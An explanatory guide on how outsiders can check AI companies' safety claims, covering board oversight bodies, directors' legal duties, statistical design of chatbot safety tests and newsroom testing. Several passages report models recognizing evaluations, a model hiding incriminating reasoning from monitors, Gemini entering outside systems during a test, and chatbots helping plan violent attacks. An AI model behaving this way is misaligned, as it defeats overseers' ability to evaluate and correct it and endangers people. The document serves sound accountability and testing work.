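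Schuett acknowledges that the evidence for all this is thin. Studies in other industries link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but nobody had studied it at AI companies. In a survey of 51 experts, 86% agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should have an internal audit team, but the survey didn't test whether such teams work. Outsiders also learn little from the team directly, because it needs permission to share its reports outside the company.

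In 2023 Schuett found no public sign of internal audit teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. According to their annual filings, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia did appear to have them, though a team set up to check financial controls may never have examined an AI model. All six signatories of the accord are now due to form internal teams. Outsiders should check who appoints the head of each team, sets that person's pay and can dismiss them. If the chief executive does all three, the team effectively works for management, even if it sends its reports to directors.

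### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Sam Altman, its chief executive, as a member. That September, it made the committee independent of management. Altman left, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, became chair. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

The committee has strong powers on paper. In an October 2025 memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, OpenAI agreed that the committee could require safety measures, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧*, a September 2026 news item on the Chinese portal 凤凰网, also reports that the committee has the final say on new models. The memorandum is much better evidence, because a user uploaded the news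 item to the portal.

Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. While working at OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots. He left in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center. METR grew out of that center, so a director who receives METR's findings about OpenAI may have helped create METR. Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. New directors seldom write that about their own company, so it is some evidence that he thinks independently.

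Christiano also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the committee gives outsiders little to verify. A founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts, makes this point in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. The committee's decisions aren't public, and its existence didn't stop OpenAI from adding mental health features to its main chatbot despite calls for caution. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee examined those features closely and approved them with conditions or never discussed them.

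### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's best-known oversight body is a trust, not a board committee. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They hold a special class of stock, Class T, that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors. Those directors will make up a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public.

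The trustees also advise the board and company leaders on risks, but their main power is over who sits on the board. If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors to stop it or replace directors who refused, which would be slow if the launch were only a week away. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' interests against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects, so its legal form doesn't require the board to put safety first either.

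The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that trustees serve one-year terms, so a trustee who displeases colleagues could lose their seat within months.

The founders also keep a great deal of power. After the share sale, a company they control will hold 50.1% of the vote on most stockholder matters, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sits on the board, and Daniela Amodei, the president, chairs it. The founders' special voting share starts to lapse if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 consecutive days. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that a 450-day transition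 would follow.

Critics have long suspected that stockholders could override Anthropic's trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 account of its design on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described a "failsafe" by which a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that the public had too little detail to judge how easily stockholders could do this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

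The trust has used its power to appoint directors, including Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic praised him for overseeing the approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. That experience is relevant to safety, though a careful reader would also check whether Novartis buys Anthropic's products.

Yoshino and Lemos complained in July that the trust worked in "near-total opacity" and that its governing agreement wasn't public. The October filing is now the first place to look for the agreement's terms, since companies often attach important agreements as exhibits. The filing is also better evidence than a blog post because investors can sue over false statements in it. Readers can check its management section to see whether Anthropic has a board committee responsible for safety. The accord calls for a committee of directors, so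 the trust alone wouldn't satisfy it.

### Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia

As of early December 2026, none of these four seems to have announced a new committee for the accord, but the committees aren't due to meet until the end of January. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, and CNA lists SpaceX among the companies that met officials on December 3, so xAI's safeguards would presumably be overseen by a committee of SpaceX's board.

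A company might give the job of overseeing safeguards to its existing audit committee. That could work, but audit committees already oversee accounts and legal compliance, and boards often choose their members for financial expertise. Meta's 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required a more specialized body, an independent privacy committee of directors. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia publish committee charters and an annual proxy statement that lists the directors and their committees. A change to a charter may be the first public sign that a company has made a committee responsible for safeguards.

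### A checklist for outsiders

Anyone can use public records to check a board committee against six questions. The table applies them to OpenAI's committee because it has operated longer than anything set up under the accord.

| Question | Where to look | OpenAI's committee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have a written charter? | Company website, securities filings, agreements with regulators | The 2025 memorandum with California sets out its main powers | Partly |
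| Are its members free of commercial ties? | Biographies, proxy statements, nonprofit tax returns | Kolter co-founded Gray Swan AI, which tests the security of AI systems; members' full business interests are hard to establish | Cannot be known in full |
| Do auditors report to it directly? | Auditors' own reports and published terms | OpenAI has outside assessors, but it is unclear whether they can go to the committee without passing through management | Unknown |
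| Can it delay a release? | Charter, agreements with regulators | Yes, under the memorandum | Yes, on paper |
| Does it publish decisions? | Company website, release documents | No, according to Just Security | No |
| Has it used its powers? | Announcements of delays, directors' statements, court records | Without published decisions, outsiders can't tell whose decision a delay was | Unknown |

An "unknown" is a reason to ask the company. OpenAI could answer the third question in one sentence without revealing secrets, and a refusal would be worth reporting. The second question takes more judgment. Kolter's company gives him expertise that a safety committee needs, but if OpenAI were a customer, he would have a financial interest in keeping that relationship friendly.

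The last question matters most and is the hardest to answer. A committee that has never delayed a release may have had no reason to, or may be unwilling to confront management. Resignations sometimes help answer it. An American public company generally has to tell securities regulators when a director resigns over a disagreement with it, but private companies have no such duty.

### Directors' legal duty of oversight

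Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law determines the duties its directors owe it. One is a duty of oversight, which the state's Court of Chancery set out in *Caremark* (1996) and its Supreme Court confirmed in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors can breach this duty by making no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention, or by having such a system and consciously ignoring its warnings, which lawyers call red flags.

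The Boeing shareholder case involved both. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. Each time, flight-control software had pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Pension funds that owned Boeing stock used their shareholder right to inspect company records, then sued the directors on the company's behalf.

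In September 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed the main claims against the directors to continue. The funds alleged that the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety, didn't regularly discuss safety and had no procedure requiring managers to report safety problems to it. The court also accepted that the first crash could count as a red flag. According to the complaint, the directors relied on management's assurances and treated the crash largely as a public relations problem. Within weeks of that crash, the Wall Street Journal had reported safety experts' claims that Boeing withheld information about the software.

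A credible public report about an AI safeguard could also serve as a red flag. Suppose directors receive evidence that a filter against weapons advice fails, along with a test that the company's own staff can repeat. They can't easily claim later that nobody warned them, and if the minutes show that they asked management nothing, shareholders would have some basis for a lawsuit. An article that no director read would help shareholders much less, because they must show that the directors knew of the warning.

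It is very hard to hold directors liable for failures of oversight. The judge in *Caremark* called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a case. Plaintiffs must show bad faith, meaning that directors knew they were failing in their duty, and even gross carelessness isn't enough. Most such suits fail before trial. The Boeing case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to the company, and no court found any director liable.

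An AI case might be harder still. Delaware judges have been reluctant to treat a bad business risk as a failure of oversight, and the claims that survive usually involve broken laws or safety problems central to the business. Aircraft makers work under detailed safety regulations, but few laws specify how well an AI filter must work. The people harmed can't bring this kind of suit unless they are shareholders, and a shareholder must generally have owned the stock when the failure happened. OpenAI's committee sits on the board of a nonprofit, which has no shareholders, so enforcing its directors' duties is up to the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

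### What Meta's Oversight Board offers as a model

Boards could also let a body outside the company make some decisions and publish its reasons. Yoshino and Lemos, members of Meta's Oversight Board, recommend this to AI companies. The Oversight Board has issued more than 200 binding decisions on whether posts stay up and more than 300 non-binding recommendations. By its own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That figure is hard to interpret without the individual cases, because "in part" could cover a great deal.

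Yoshino and Lemos want an oversight body to have funding that the company can't withdraw, and members from around the world who serve fixed, staggered terms and can be removed only for cause. The body would apply standards that the company can't change for convenience, such as international human rights law, and publish reasoned decisions. The company would have to respond in public, even to advice it was free to reject. OpenAI's committee falls well short of this, and Anthropic's trustees, who serve one-year terms, have much less job security than Yoshino and Lemos recommend.

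The main objection is that a body created by a company remains dependent on it. The founding member who wrote in Just Security concedes much of this. Meta chose many of the first members, including the author, and is still the only contributor to the trust that pays for the board. The author maintains that this hasn't compromised the board's independence and notes that the board now recruits its own members. A member is not a neutral judge of that, but outsiders can check by reading the board's published decisions against Meta. For example, when Meta removed an anti-scam video that Taiwanese authorities had posted, the board overturned the decision and Meta reversed course.

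The body depends on the company for money, and the company also decides what the body may rule on. Meta gave its board binding power over individual posts, where a mistake is usually easy to correct. An AI company would have to let outsiders block a model that might earn billions of dollars, and it would be tempted to let them rule on smaller questions instead. It could also close the body down. Schuett recalls that Google shut an external advisory council on AI a week after announcing it.

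The Just Security article proposes funding oversight through an industry-wide fund, so that no single company controls the money. It also suggests that the Oversight Board present its annual report directly to Meta's directors and make it available to shareholders before their annual meeting. An AI company could adopt the second idea and still control its releases, and its directors would formally receive any criticism in the report.

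## Turning a safety claim into a test that outsiders can run

A board is more likely to act on an outside report if the company's engineers can rerun the test behind it. To design such a test, outsiders start with a claim the company has made. A good source of claims is a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra did better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all six of OpenAI's evaluations for users under 18, which include self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. It also says that OpenAI designed Astra to encourage contact with parents, counselors or other trusted people when it recognizes signs that a teenager may need support.

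Neither claim is ready to test as written. Astra could beat GPT-5.6 Sol even if both did badly, and OpenAI warns that these scores come from difficult cases and don't show how often failures occur in normal use. The claim about trusted people applies only when the model "recognizes" signs, so a model that missed every sign wouldn't contradict it. Testers can fix this by having clinicians decide in advance which conversations contain signs that a competent adult would notice.

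The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the watchdog group Common Sense Media, has already run a test of this kind on ChatGPT for Teens. The product is a set of protections and features that OpenAI turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The institute tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on October 7, 2026, rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk". OpenAI says the testing was flawed, and the dispute is largely about choices that testers have to make before they start.

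### Six choices to make in advance

The table sets out a test of OpenAI's claims about self-harm. The test uses conversations a real teenager might have, with no attempt to trick the model. Adults play the teenagers, after checking that they have legal permission to test this way.

| Choice | In this test |
|---|---|
| System and version | ChatGPT for Teens on the web, with the model name on the screen and the date of each conversation |
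| Kind of user | Accounts registered to a 15-year-old in one country, each linked to a parent account for at least a day |
| Situation | 300 different conversations of about ten messages, written with clinicians; some state the risk outright and others let it emerge gradually |
| Failure | ChatGPT never encourages the user to contact a trusted adult, a crisis line or a health professional, or it gives a reply that clinicians judge likely to increase the danger |
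| Comparison | The same conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI still offers it to teenagers |
| Threshold | Failure in no more than 5% of conversations |

If GPT-5.6 Sol is no longer available, outsiders can't check whether Astra improved on it, but they can still check whether Astra meets the threshold.

Testers need to choose the kind of user carefully because OpenAI identifies teenagers in two ways, by the age they give and by a system that predicts age from how people use their accounts. Accounts registered to teenagers don't test the prediction system, so the institute tested it separately with accounts registered to adults. Over many days, none of them switched to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. In the Los Angeles Times opinion piece *OpenAI says ChatGPT is safer for teens* (2026), a researcher at RAND notes that OpenAI's launch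 materials didn't give the share of actual teenagers the system identifies. Outsiders can show that the system misses particular accounts, but they would need a large group of real teenagers to estimate that share.

The same researcher describes earlier tests in which chatbots missed warning signs that built up over a long conversation, so testing with single questions isn't enough. A fixed script is easy to repeat, but it stops making sense if the model's reply is unexpected. Testers can decide in advance what the imaginary teenager reveals and when, then adapt the wording to the model's replies.

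The definition of failure can greatly change the result. In *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, Raj reports the institute's results for 201 prompts that clinical experts said called for crisis resources. After the launch, 23% of replies named a crisis hotline, 58% referred the user to a specific kind of professional and 74% offered some medical resource. The failure rate on the same replies is therefore 77%, 42% or 26%, depending on which response the tester requires. A tester who chooses the definition after seeing the replies can choose which of these rates to report.

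Testers must also decide whether to count messages or conversations. In one set of mental health evaluations for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. A conversation with 19 good replies and one dangerous reply scores 95% by that measure. The dangerous reply may matter most for a teenager in danger, so the test in the table counts the whole conversation as a failure.

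### How many conversations are enough

Suppose the testers run 300 different conversations and see no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. A safeguard that fails in 1% of conversations would produce no failures in 300 of them about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. At any higher failure rate, a clean result would be less likely. Testers can therefore report 1% as the 95% upper bound, which is roughly the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time.

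When every test conversation is clean, dividing three by the number of conversations gives an approximate upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is about 3% for a hundred conversations and about 10% for thirty.

If 12 of the 300 conversations fail, the observed rate is 4%, with a 95% interval of about 2.3% to 6.9%. This comes from the Wilson formula, which works better for rare events than the usual "plus or minus" margin. With observed rate p, number of trials n, and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the two ends are:

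(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The observed 4% is under the 5% threshold, but the interval extends above it, so the testers can't say whether the safeguard passed. With 300 conversations, the whole interval is below 5% if there are 7 or fewer failures, and above 5% if there are 23 or more. Anything from 8 to 22 is inconclusive. Publishing these cutoffs before the test begins helps protect the testers from accusations that they moved the threshold afterward.

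Testers need far more trials to find rare failures. They need about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that happens once in a thousand conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 0.02% of replies in ordinary ChatGPT use would break its mental health rules. OpenAI got this figure by taking past conversations, having the new model rewrite the last reply, and grading the results automatically. An outsider sampling similar conversations would need about 15,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such reply.

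This is why outsiders do better to test difficult situations, where failures are common enough to measure. But the results apply only to situations like the ones they tested, so a 4% failure rate in conversations about self-harm doesn't mean that ChatGPT fails 4% of teenagers.

### Why repeated runs mislead

Writing 300 good conversations is slow, so testers may be tempted to write 30 and run each ten times. This gives less information than 300 different conversations would, because a model that handles a scenario well once will probably handle it well again, even though its replies vary from run to run.

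Statisticians use a within-scenario correlation to measure how similar the results of repeated runs are. A correlation of zero means one run's result doesn't help predict the next run of the same scenario, while a correlation of one means all ten runs always agree. To find how many independent trials the runs are equivalent to, testers divide the total number of runs by 1 + (runs per scenario − 1) × correlation. For 300 runs, with ten per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, they divide 300 by 5.5 and get about 55 independent trials.

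| Correlation within each scenario | Independent trials that 300 runs are worth | Upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

Repeating the same scenarios more times adds little information, and testing thirty new ones would add far more. At a correlation of 0.5, running the 30 scenarios a hundred times each (3,000 runs) would provide only as much information as about 59 independent trials.

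If a test produces no failures, the testers can't calculate the correlation from its results. They can estimate it from an earlier test that did produce failures, or report the cautious 10% bound, which counts each scenario once. Ten conversations on one account also don't give independent results if ChatGPT carries information between them.

### Comparing two versions

Showing that a model improved takes more data than showing that it fails. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol fails in 8% of conversations and Astra in 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, testers would need about 550 conversations with each model. Running the same conversations on both models usually reduces that number, because testers can focus on the conversations where the result changed.

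The institute compared ChatGPT before and after the teen launch. Replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23% of the 201 prompts, and replies offering any medical resource fell from 77% to 74%. If the two rounds count as separate samples, the 95% interval for the first fall is about 1 to 19 percentage points. The interval for the second change runs from an 11-point fall to a 5-point rise, so that change may well be chance. After the launch, 26% of replies offered no medical resource, with an interval of about 20% to 32%. The evidence that ChatGPT missed many referrals is therefore stronger than the evidence that the teen version made referrals rarer.

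A drop after the launch might have another cause, since OpenAI changes its models often. Testers can check by running the same prompts on adult accounts in both rounds. If the adult results fall by the same amount, the teen settings probably didn't cause the drop.

Making many comparisons raises the chance of a false positive. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI counts a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. It discloses that it doesn't correct for the number of comparisons, so about one in ten could look significant even if nothing had changed. Outsiders who test six categories should either disclose the same limitation or set a stricter threshold for each category.

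### Scoring the replies

Two people can read the same reply and disagree about whether it encouraged a teenager to get help. Anthropic acknowledges that in conversations about suicide, users' intentions are often ambiguous and the right response isn't always clear. Written criteria with examples reduce the disagreement. For instance, "Could you tell your aunt tonight?" might count as a referral, while "You don't have to face this alone" would not. Scoring each question separately also helps, because a single grade for quality could hide missing referrals. According to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), the institute's clinical reviewers found much of the crisis content sound, yet many conversations lacked a referral they should have contained.

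Two raters should score every reply without seeing each other's scores or knowing which model or round it came from. Their percentage agreement can be misleading when failures are rare. If each rater marks 15 of 300 replies as failures, but both mark only six of the same replies, they still agree on 94% of all replies because both passed 276.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by one minus the chance agreement. Here chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. Kappa is one for perfect agreement and zero for agreement no better than chance, so 0.37 is poor. The raters should clarify the criteria and score the replies again before anyone publishes a failure rate. A third rater can settle the remaining disagreements, but the report should give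 the kappa from before that step.

AI graders make large tests affordable. OpenAI uses them for its own evaluations but cautions that their labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behavior. Suppose a grader reads 3,000 replies, catches all 30 real failures, and wrongly flags 1% of the good replies. It would flag about 60 replies, half of them by mistake, so people should check every flagged reply.

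Checking the replies that the grader passed is harder. If people read a random 300 of the remaining 2,940 and find no missed failures, the upper bound on the miss rate is again 1%, so the grader could have missed up to about 29 failures, and the true total could be almost twice what the testers counted. Using a grader from a different developer also makes sense, because a grader may share blind spots with a closely related model.

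The test also needs harmless requests, because a chatbot that answered every message with a hotline number would pass the self-harm test but couldn't help a teenager write an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*. Testers can pair each risky conversation with a harmless one that uses similar vocabulary but lacks the signs of danger, then count unnecessary refusals or warnings. Developers also report both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic says the model rarely refused harmless requests but responded safely to single harmful requests slightly less often than its predecessor, mainly when they were about illegal substances.

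### Versions, account history and region

Two versions of a model with the same name can behave very differently. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the versions of August 15 and October 3, 2025 on deliberately difficult conversations. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 93% on mental health and from 51% to 98% on emotional reliance. OpenAI created these two evaluations for the October launch, so it may have trained the older version to somewhat different standards. Even so, the results of a test run that September would have been out of date within weeks.

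Model updates can also make a test out of date by the time it is published. On the day the institute published its assessment, OpenAI released a new card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers updates to two models it had documented two weeks earlier and includes a section on users under 18. Testers who learn of an update partway through a test should report the results from before and after it separately.

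Account history matters because some safeguards draw on a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI says its safety context feature combines warning signs from several conversations. The institute received no parental alerts from more than a dozen new accounts, despite explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. It received four alerts in several weeks of wider testing, all from accounts that had held such conversations for weeks. The institute infers that alerts depend on accumulated history, not on the severity of what a teenager says. That explanation fits the results, but four alerts are too few to establish it.

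OpenAI objects that most of the testing may have happened before the parental controls were fully active. According to Raj, the company told the institute that parent and teen accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive. The institute replied that it had tested accounts linked for shorter and longer periods. Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* adds that the institute had confirmed with OpenAI before testing that the teen features were fully launched. That doesn't quite answer the objection, because a fully launched feature can still take three hours to start working on newly linked accounts. A count of alerts from accounts linked for more than three hours would settle most of the dispute.

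The number of accounts matters more than the number of prompts. If 13 accounts, all linked for long enough, produced no alerts, the upper bound on the alert rate would be about 21%. With so few trials, the exact calculation is better than dividing three by 13. This result would rightly alarm a parent, but it wouldn't show that alerts never work.

The institute's accounts were all based in the San Francisco Bay Area, so its results may not hold elsewhere. Crisis lines differ between countries, and a company may introduce a feature or comply with a law in one place before others. California's Adam's Law, which covers crisis referrals, parental alerts and age checks, takes effect in July 2027. After that, a test in Sacramento might be a poor guide to the protections a teenager in Manila gets.

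### What to record for replication

Someone who wasn't involved should be able to repeat the test from the testers' records alone. For each conversation, the record should include:

- the date, time, product, model name on the screen, and whether the tester used the website, the app or the API (the connection that lets software send requests directly to the model);
- the account's stated age, creation date, location, language, subscription, memory setting, earlier test conversations and links to a parent account;
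- every message and reply in full, with the time of any alert, block or account closure;
- both raters' scores, the final score and the reason for leaving out any conversation.

Testing a model through the API can give different results from testing the product, because the API may lack the product's protections. Anthropic says it runs its evaluations of conversations about suicide without the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message in the product. That gives it a clearer view of the model itself, but the results may differ from what a user sees.

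Testers should also publish their criteria, sample size and threshold before they begin. Good records let them correct mistakes later, which even developers have to do. On September 22, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, after finding that it had misconfigured the evaluation.

Publishing every conversation in advance would let a developer change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw, a risk described in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Testers could instead publish half the conversations and keep the rest for a later round. If the model improves only on the published half, the developer may have trained it on those conversations.

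### When a model recognizes a test

Models can detect that outsiders are testing them, as GPT-5.6 Sol showed signs of doing when METR tested it. This makes a clean result harder to trust, though a failure still counts. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. On September 9, OpenAI added to the Astra card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, partly because of this problem.

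OpenAI checks whether a model's written reasoning discusses how someone will grade or monitor it, but stresses that this measures only what the model writes down. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. A decline in such remarks could therefore mean that Astra thinks about tests less often or that it mentions them less often. Outsiders usually can't see the full reasoning.

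In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks for long-term goals, but he doubts that test results reveal much about other settings.

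One experiment suggests that realistic tests can be hard for a model to recognize. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of coding sessions, one real and one partly simulated, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the imitation were perfect. But coding sessions differ from conversations with a distressed teenager, and OpenAI built its simulations from internal records that outsiders don't have.

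Outsiders use the same website as everyone else, so their tests can look like ordinary use. That becomes less likely if they open a new account and hold thirty neatly punctuated conversations about self-harm in one afternoon. Mixing in homework questions and spreading the conversations over weeks makes a test more realistic. Testers can also mix their scripts with real conversations, shared with permission, and ask a different model to pick out the scripts. If it does so easily, the scripts need rewriting. Testers can also run some conversations with an obvious sign of testing, such as an account named "safety eval". If the AI fails less often when the sign is present, clean results from the other conversations deserve less trust, because it may have recognized some of those as tests too.

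### What the test can't reach

Astra's card describes encryption, access controls and monitoring that apply inside OpenAI. Nobody can test these through a teenager's account, and a model that responds kindly to teenagers might still ignore limits when working for the company's engineers.

Even within the product, outsiders usually can't separate the effect of training from the effect of a filter, which matters if the company later removes the filter. OpenAI ran many of its evaluations on Astra without the wider system's safeguards, but kept the teen protections on when testing for users under 18. So an outside result that differs from a figure in the card doesn't by itself show that either is wrong.

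Rare, catastrophic misuse needs a different kind of test, because an attacker keeps looking for failures after the first refusal. A safeguard that blocks 99% of independent attempts has only about a 37% chance of blocking a hundred in a row. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, so they may succeed more often. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips to search automatically for general ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. No community group can match that, and a few hundred ordinary conversations don't show whether a safeguard would stop a determined attacker.

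Outsiders also mostly can't test monitoring that acts after a reply. Parental alerts are an exception because testers can hold the parent's account themselves, but they need to allow time for an alert to arrive. The institute looked for alerts from its new accounts within an hour, but some alerts in its wider testing came hours or days after the first mention of a crisis.

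## How journalists test safeguards and obtain internal evidence

Journalists can run the same tests as other outsiders, and people inside companies sometimes give them documents or tell them what happened. A document may show what the company meant a safeguard to do, which tests of its behavior can't show. Inside sources can also reveal failures that leave no trace in the product. In September 2026, for example, Google confirmed after a Wall Street Journal report that its Gemini model had entered outside companies' systems during a test.

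### How a newsroom tests a product

Journalists often start a test from a company's promise, or from a court case in which a safeguard seems to have failed. They usually write the questions for the chatbot with a group that knows the subject. They save each reply immediately because a chatbot may delete an answer seconds after displaying it.

Before publishing, reporters give the company a chance to respond, which journalists call the right of reply. The company can respond properly only if it receives the test questions, the AI's answers, the dates and the account settings. Its engineers can then look up the conversations and may find a mistake, such as a test account registered with the wrong age. If the company receives only the headline figure, it can do little more than issue a general statement about its commitment to safety.

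However, the company may patch its system's responses to those exact questions before the story appears. Reporters can check for this by asking new questions on the same subject on publication day and again some weeks later.

Testing may also break the company's rules. In written answers published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media noted that OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "unsolicited safety testing" and that Character.AI's terms barred users from misrepresenting their affiliation. A reporter who poses as a 13-year-old is likely to break rules like these. A large newsroom can cope with losing an account and has lawyers to answer a threatening letter, but a freelancer may have neither advantage.

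### CNN's test of ten chatbots

In November and December 2025, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, tested whether chatbots would help a teenager plan violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists the ten chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika.

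The testers used 18 scenarios, nine set in the United States and nine in Ireland, according to The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel*. The scenarios included school shootings, stabbings, political assassinations and bombings. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* adds that the testers based the scenarios on real attacks and included cues that a chatbot could pick up, such as racist or antisemitic language.

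The testers posed as "Daniel" in the United States and "Liam" in Ireland, and asked four questions in each conversation. According to Antena 3's *Investigație CNN*, a Romanian version of CNN's report, the questions began with signs of a troubled state of mind, then turned to past attacks, and finally to targets and weapons. Eight of the ten chatbots gave usable help with targets or weapons more than half the time. Perplexity did so in 100% of tests and Meta AI in 97%. Claude and My AI refused more often than they helped. Only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of violence. It did so in 76% of responses, compared with an average of 12% for all ten chatbots.

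IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026) reports more than 700 responses, which fits ten chatbots answering four questions in each of 18 scenarios (720 responses). Only the last two questions asked for targets and weapons, so each chatbot's score probably rests on 36 replies. Meta AI's 97% would then be 35 out of 36, one reply away from Perplexity's score. That difference is too small to be meaningful, but Claude's score is much too far from both for the gap to be chance.

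Some chatbots began to answer, then deleted the text and refused to go on. The testers counted these cases as help if the deleted text was usable and they had captured it, which probably raised some of the rates. This scoring seems right for a teenager who reads quickly or takes a screenshot, but it treats a filter that worked late like one that didn't work at all. A fuller report would give the number of such cases for each product.

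CNN sent all ten companies the full results, including the questions and replies. Meta said it had taken steps "to fix the issue identified" but gave no details. Google and OpenAI said they had since introduced new models, and Microsoft's Copilot team said new safety measures had improved its answers. Perplexity disputed the method but didn't explain why. Replika pointed out that its app is only for adults, which is a fair reason to treat its result separately, since the company never claimed the app was safe for a 13-year-old. DeepSeek didn't reply.

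The results were at least ten weeks old when they came out on March 11, 2026. The companies' replies may well be true, but they are new safety claims, and checking them would mean rerunning the 18 scenarios. Other newsrooms can do some of this work. On the day CNN published, Futurism followed up on its earlier finding about Character.AI and reported that the site still hosted chatbots modeled on real mass shooters.

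### A comparison with ordinary search

Some of the help in CNN's test was public information. A senator's office address is on his website, and schools usually post their campus maps online. A chatbot that gives the address to someone who has just asked how to make the senator pay for his crimes has still failed to detect the danger, but a reader may reasonably ask whether it made an attack any easier than a search engine would have.

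NPR included that comparison when it tested a different safeguard with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. In one, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that every chatbot rejected that question's premise, and that on average the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time.

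NPR counted how often each tool left a falsehood entirely unchallenged. The chatbots did better than traditional search engines, while the AI summaries at the top of search results did worse. NPR reported in its headline that the chatbots did "surprisingly well", although a failure rate of one in four could have made an alarming headline. Each product's score is based on only 30 questions, so one answer moves it by more than three percentage points. Still, it is a good sign when a newsroom publishes a result that favors the companies, because readers who see only failures can't tell how many tests found no problems and went unpublished.

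### How reporters check a leaked document

An investigation based on documents usually starts with a source who supplies them. The reporter needs to know how the source got the documents, who else has them, and what the source wants. A document can be genuine even if the source has a grudge, but the grudge may explain why the source supplied only some of the pages.

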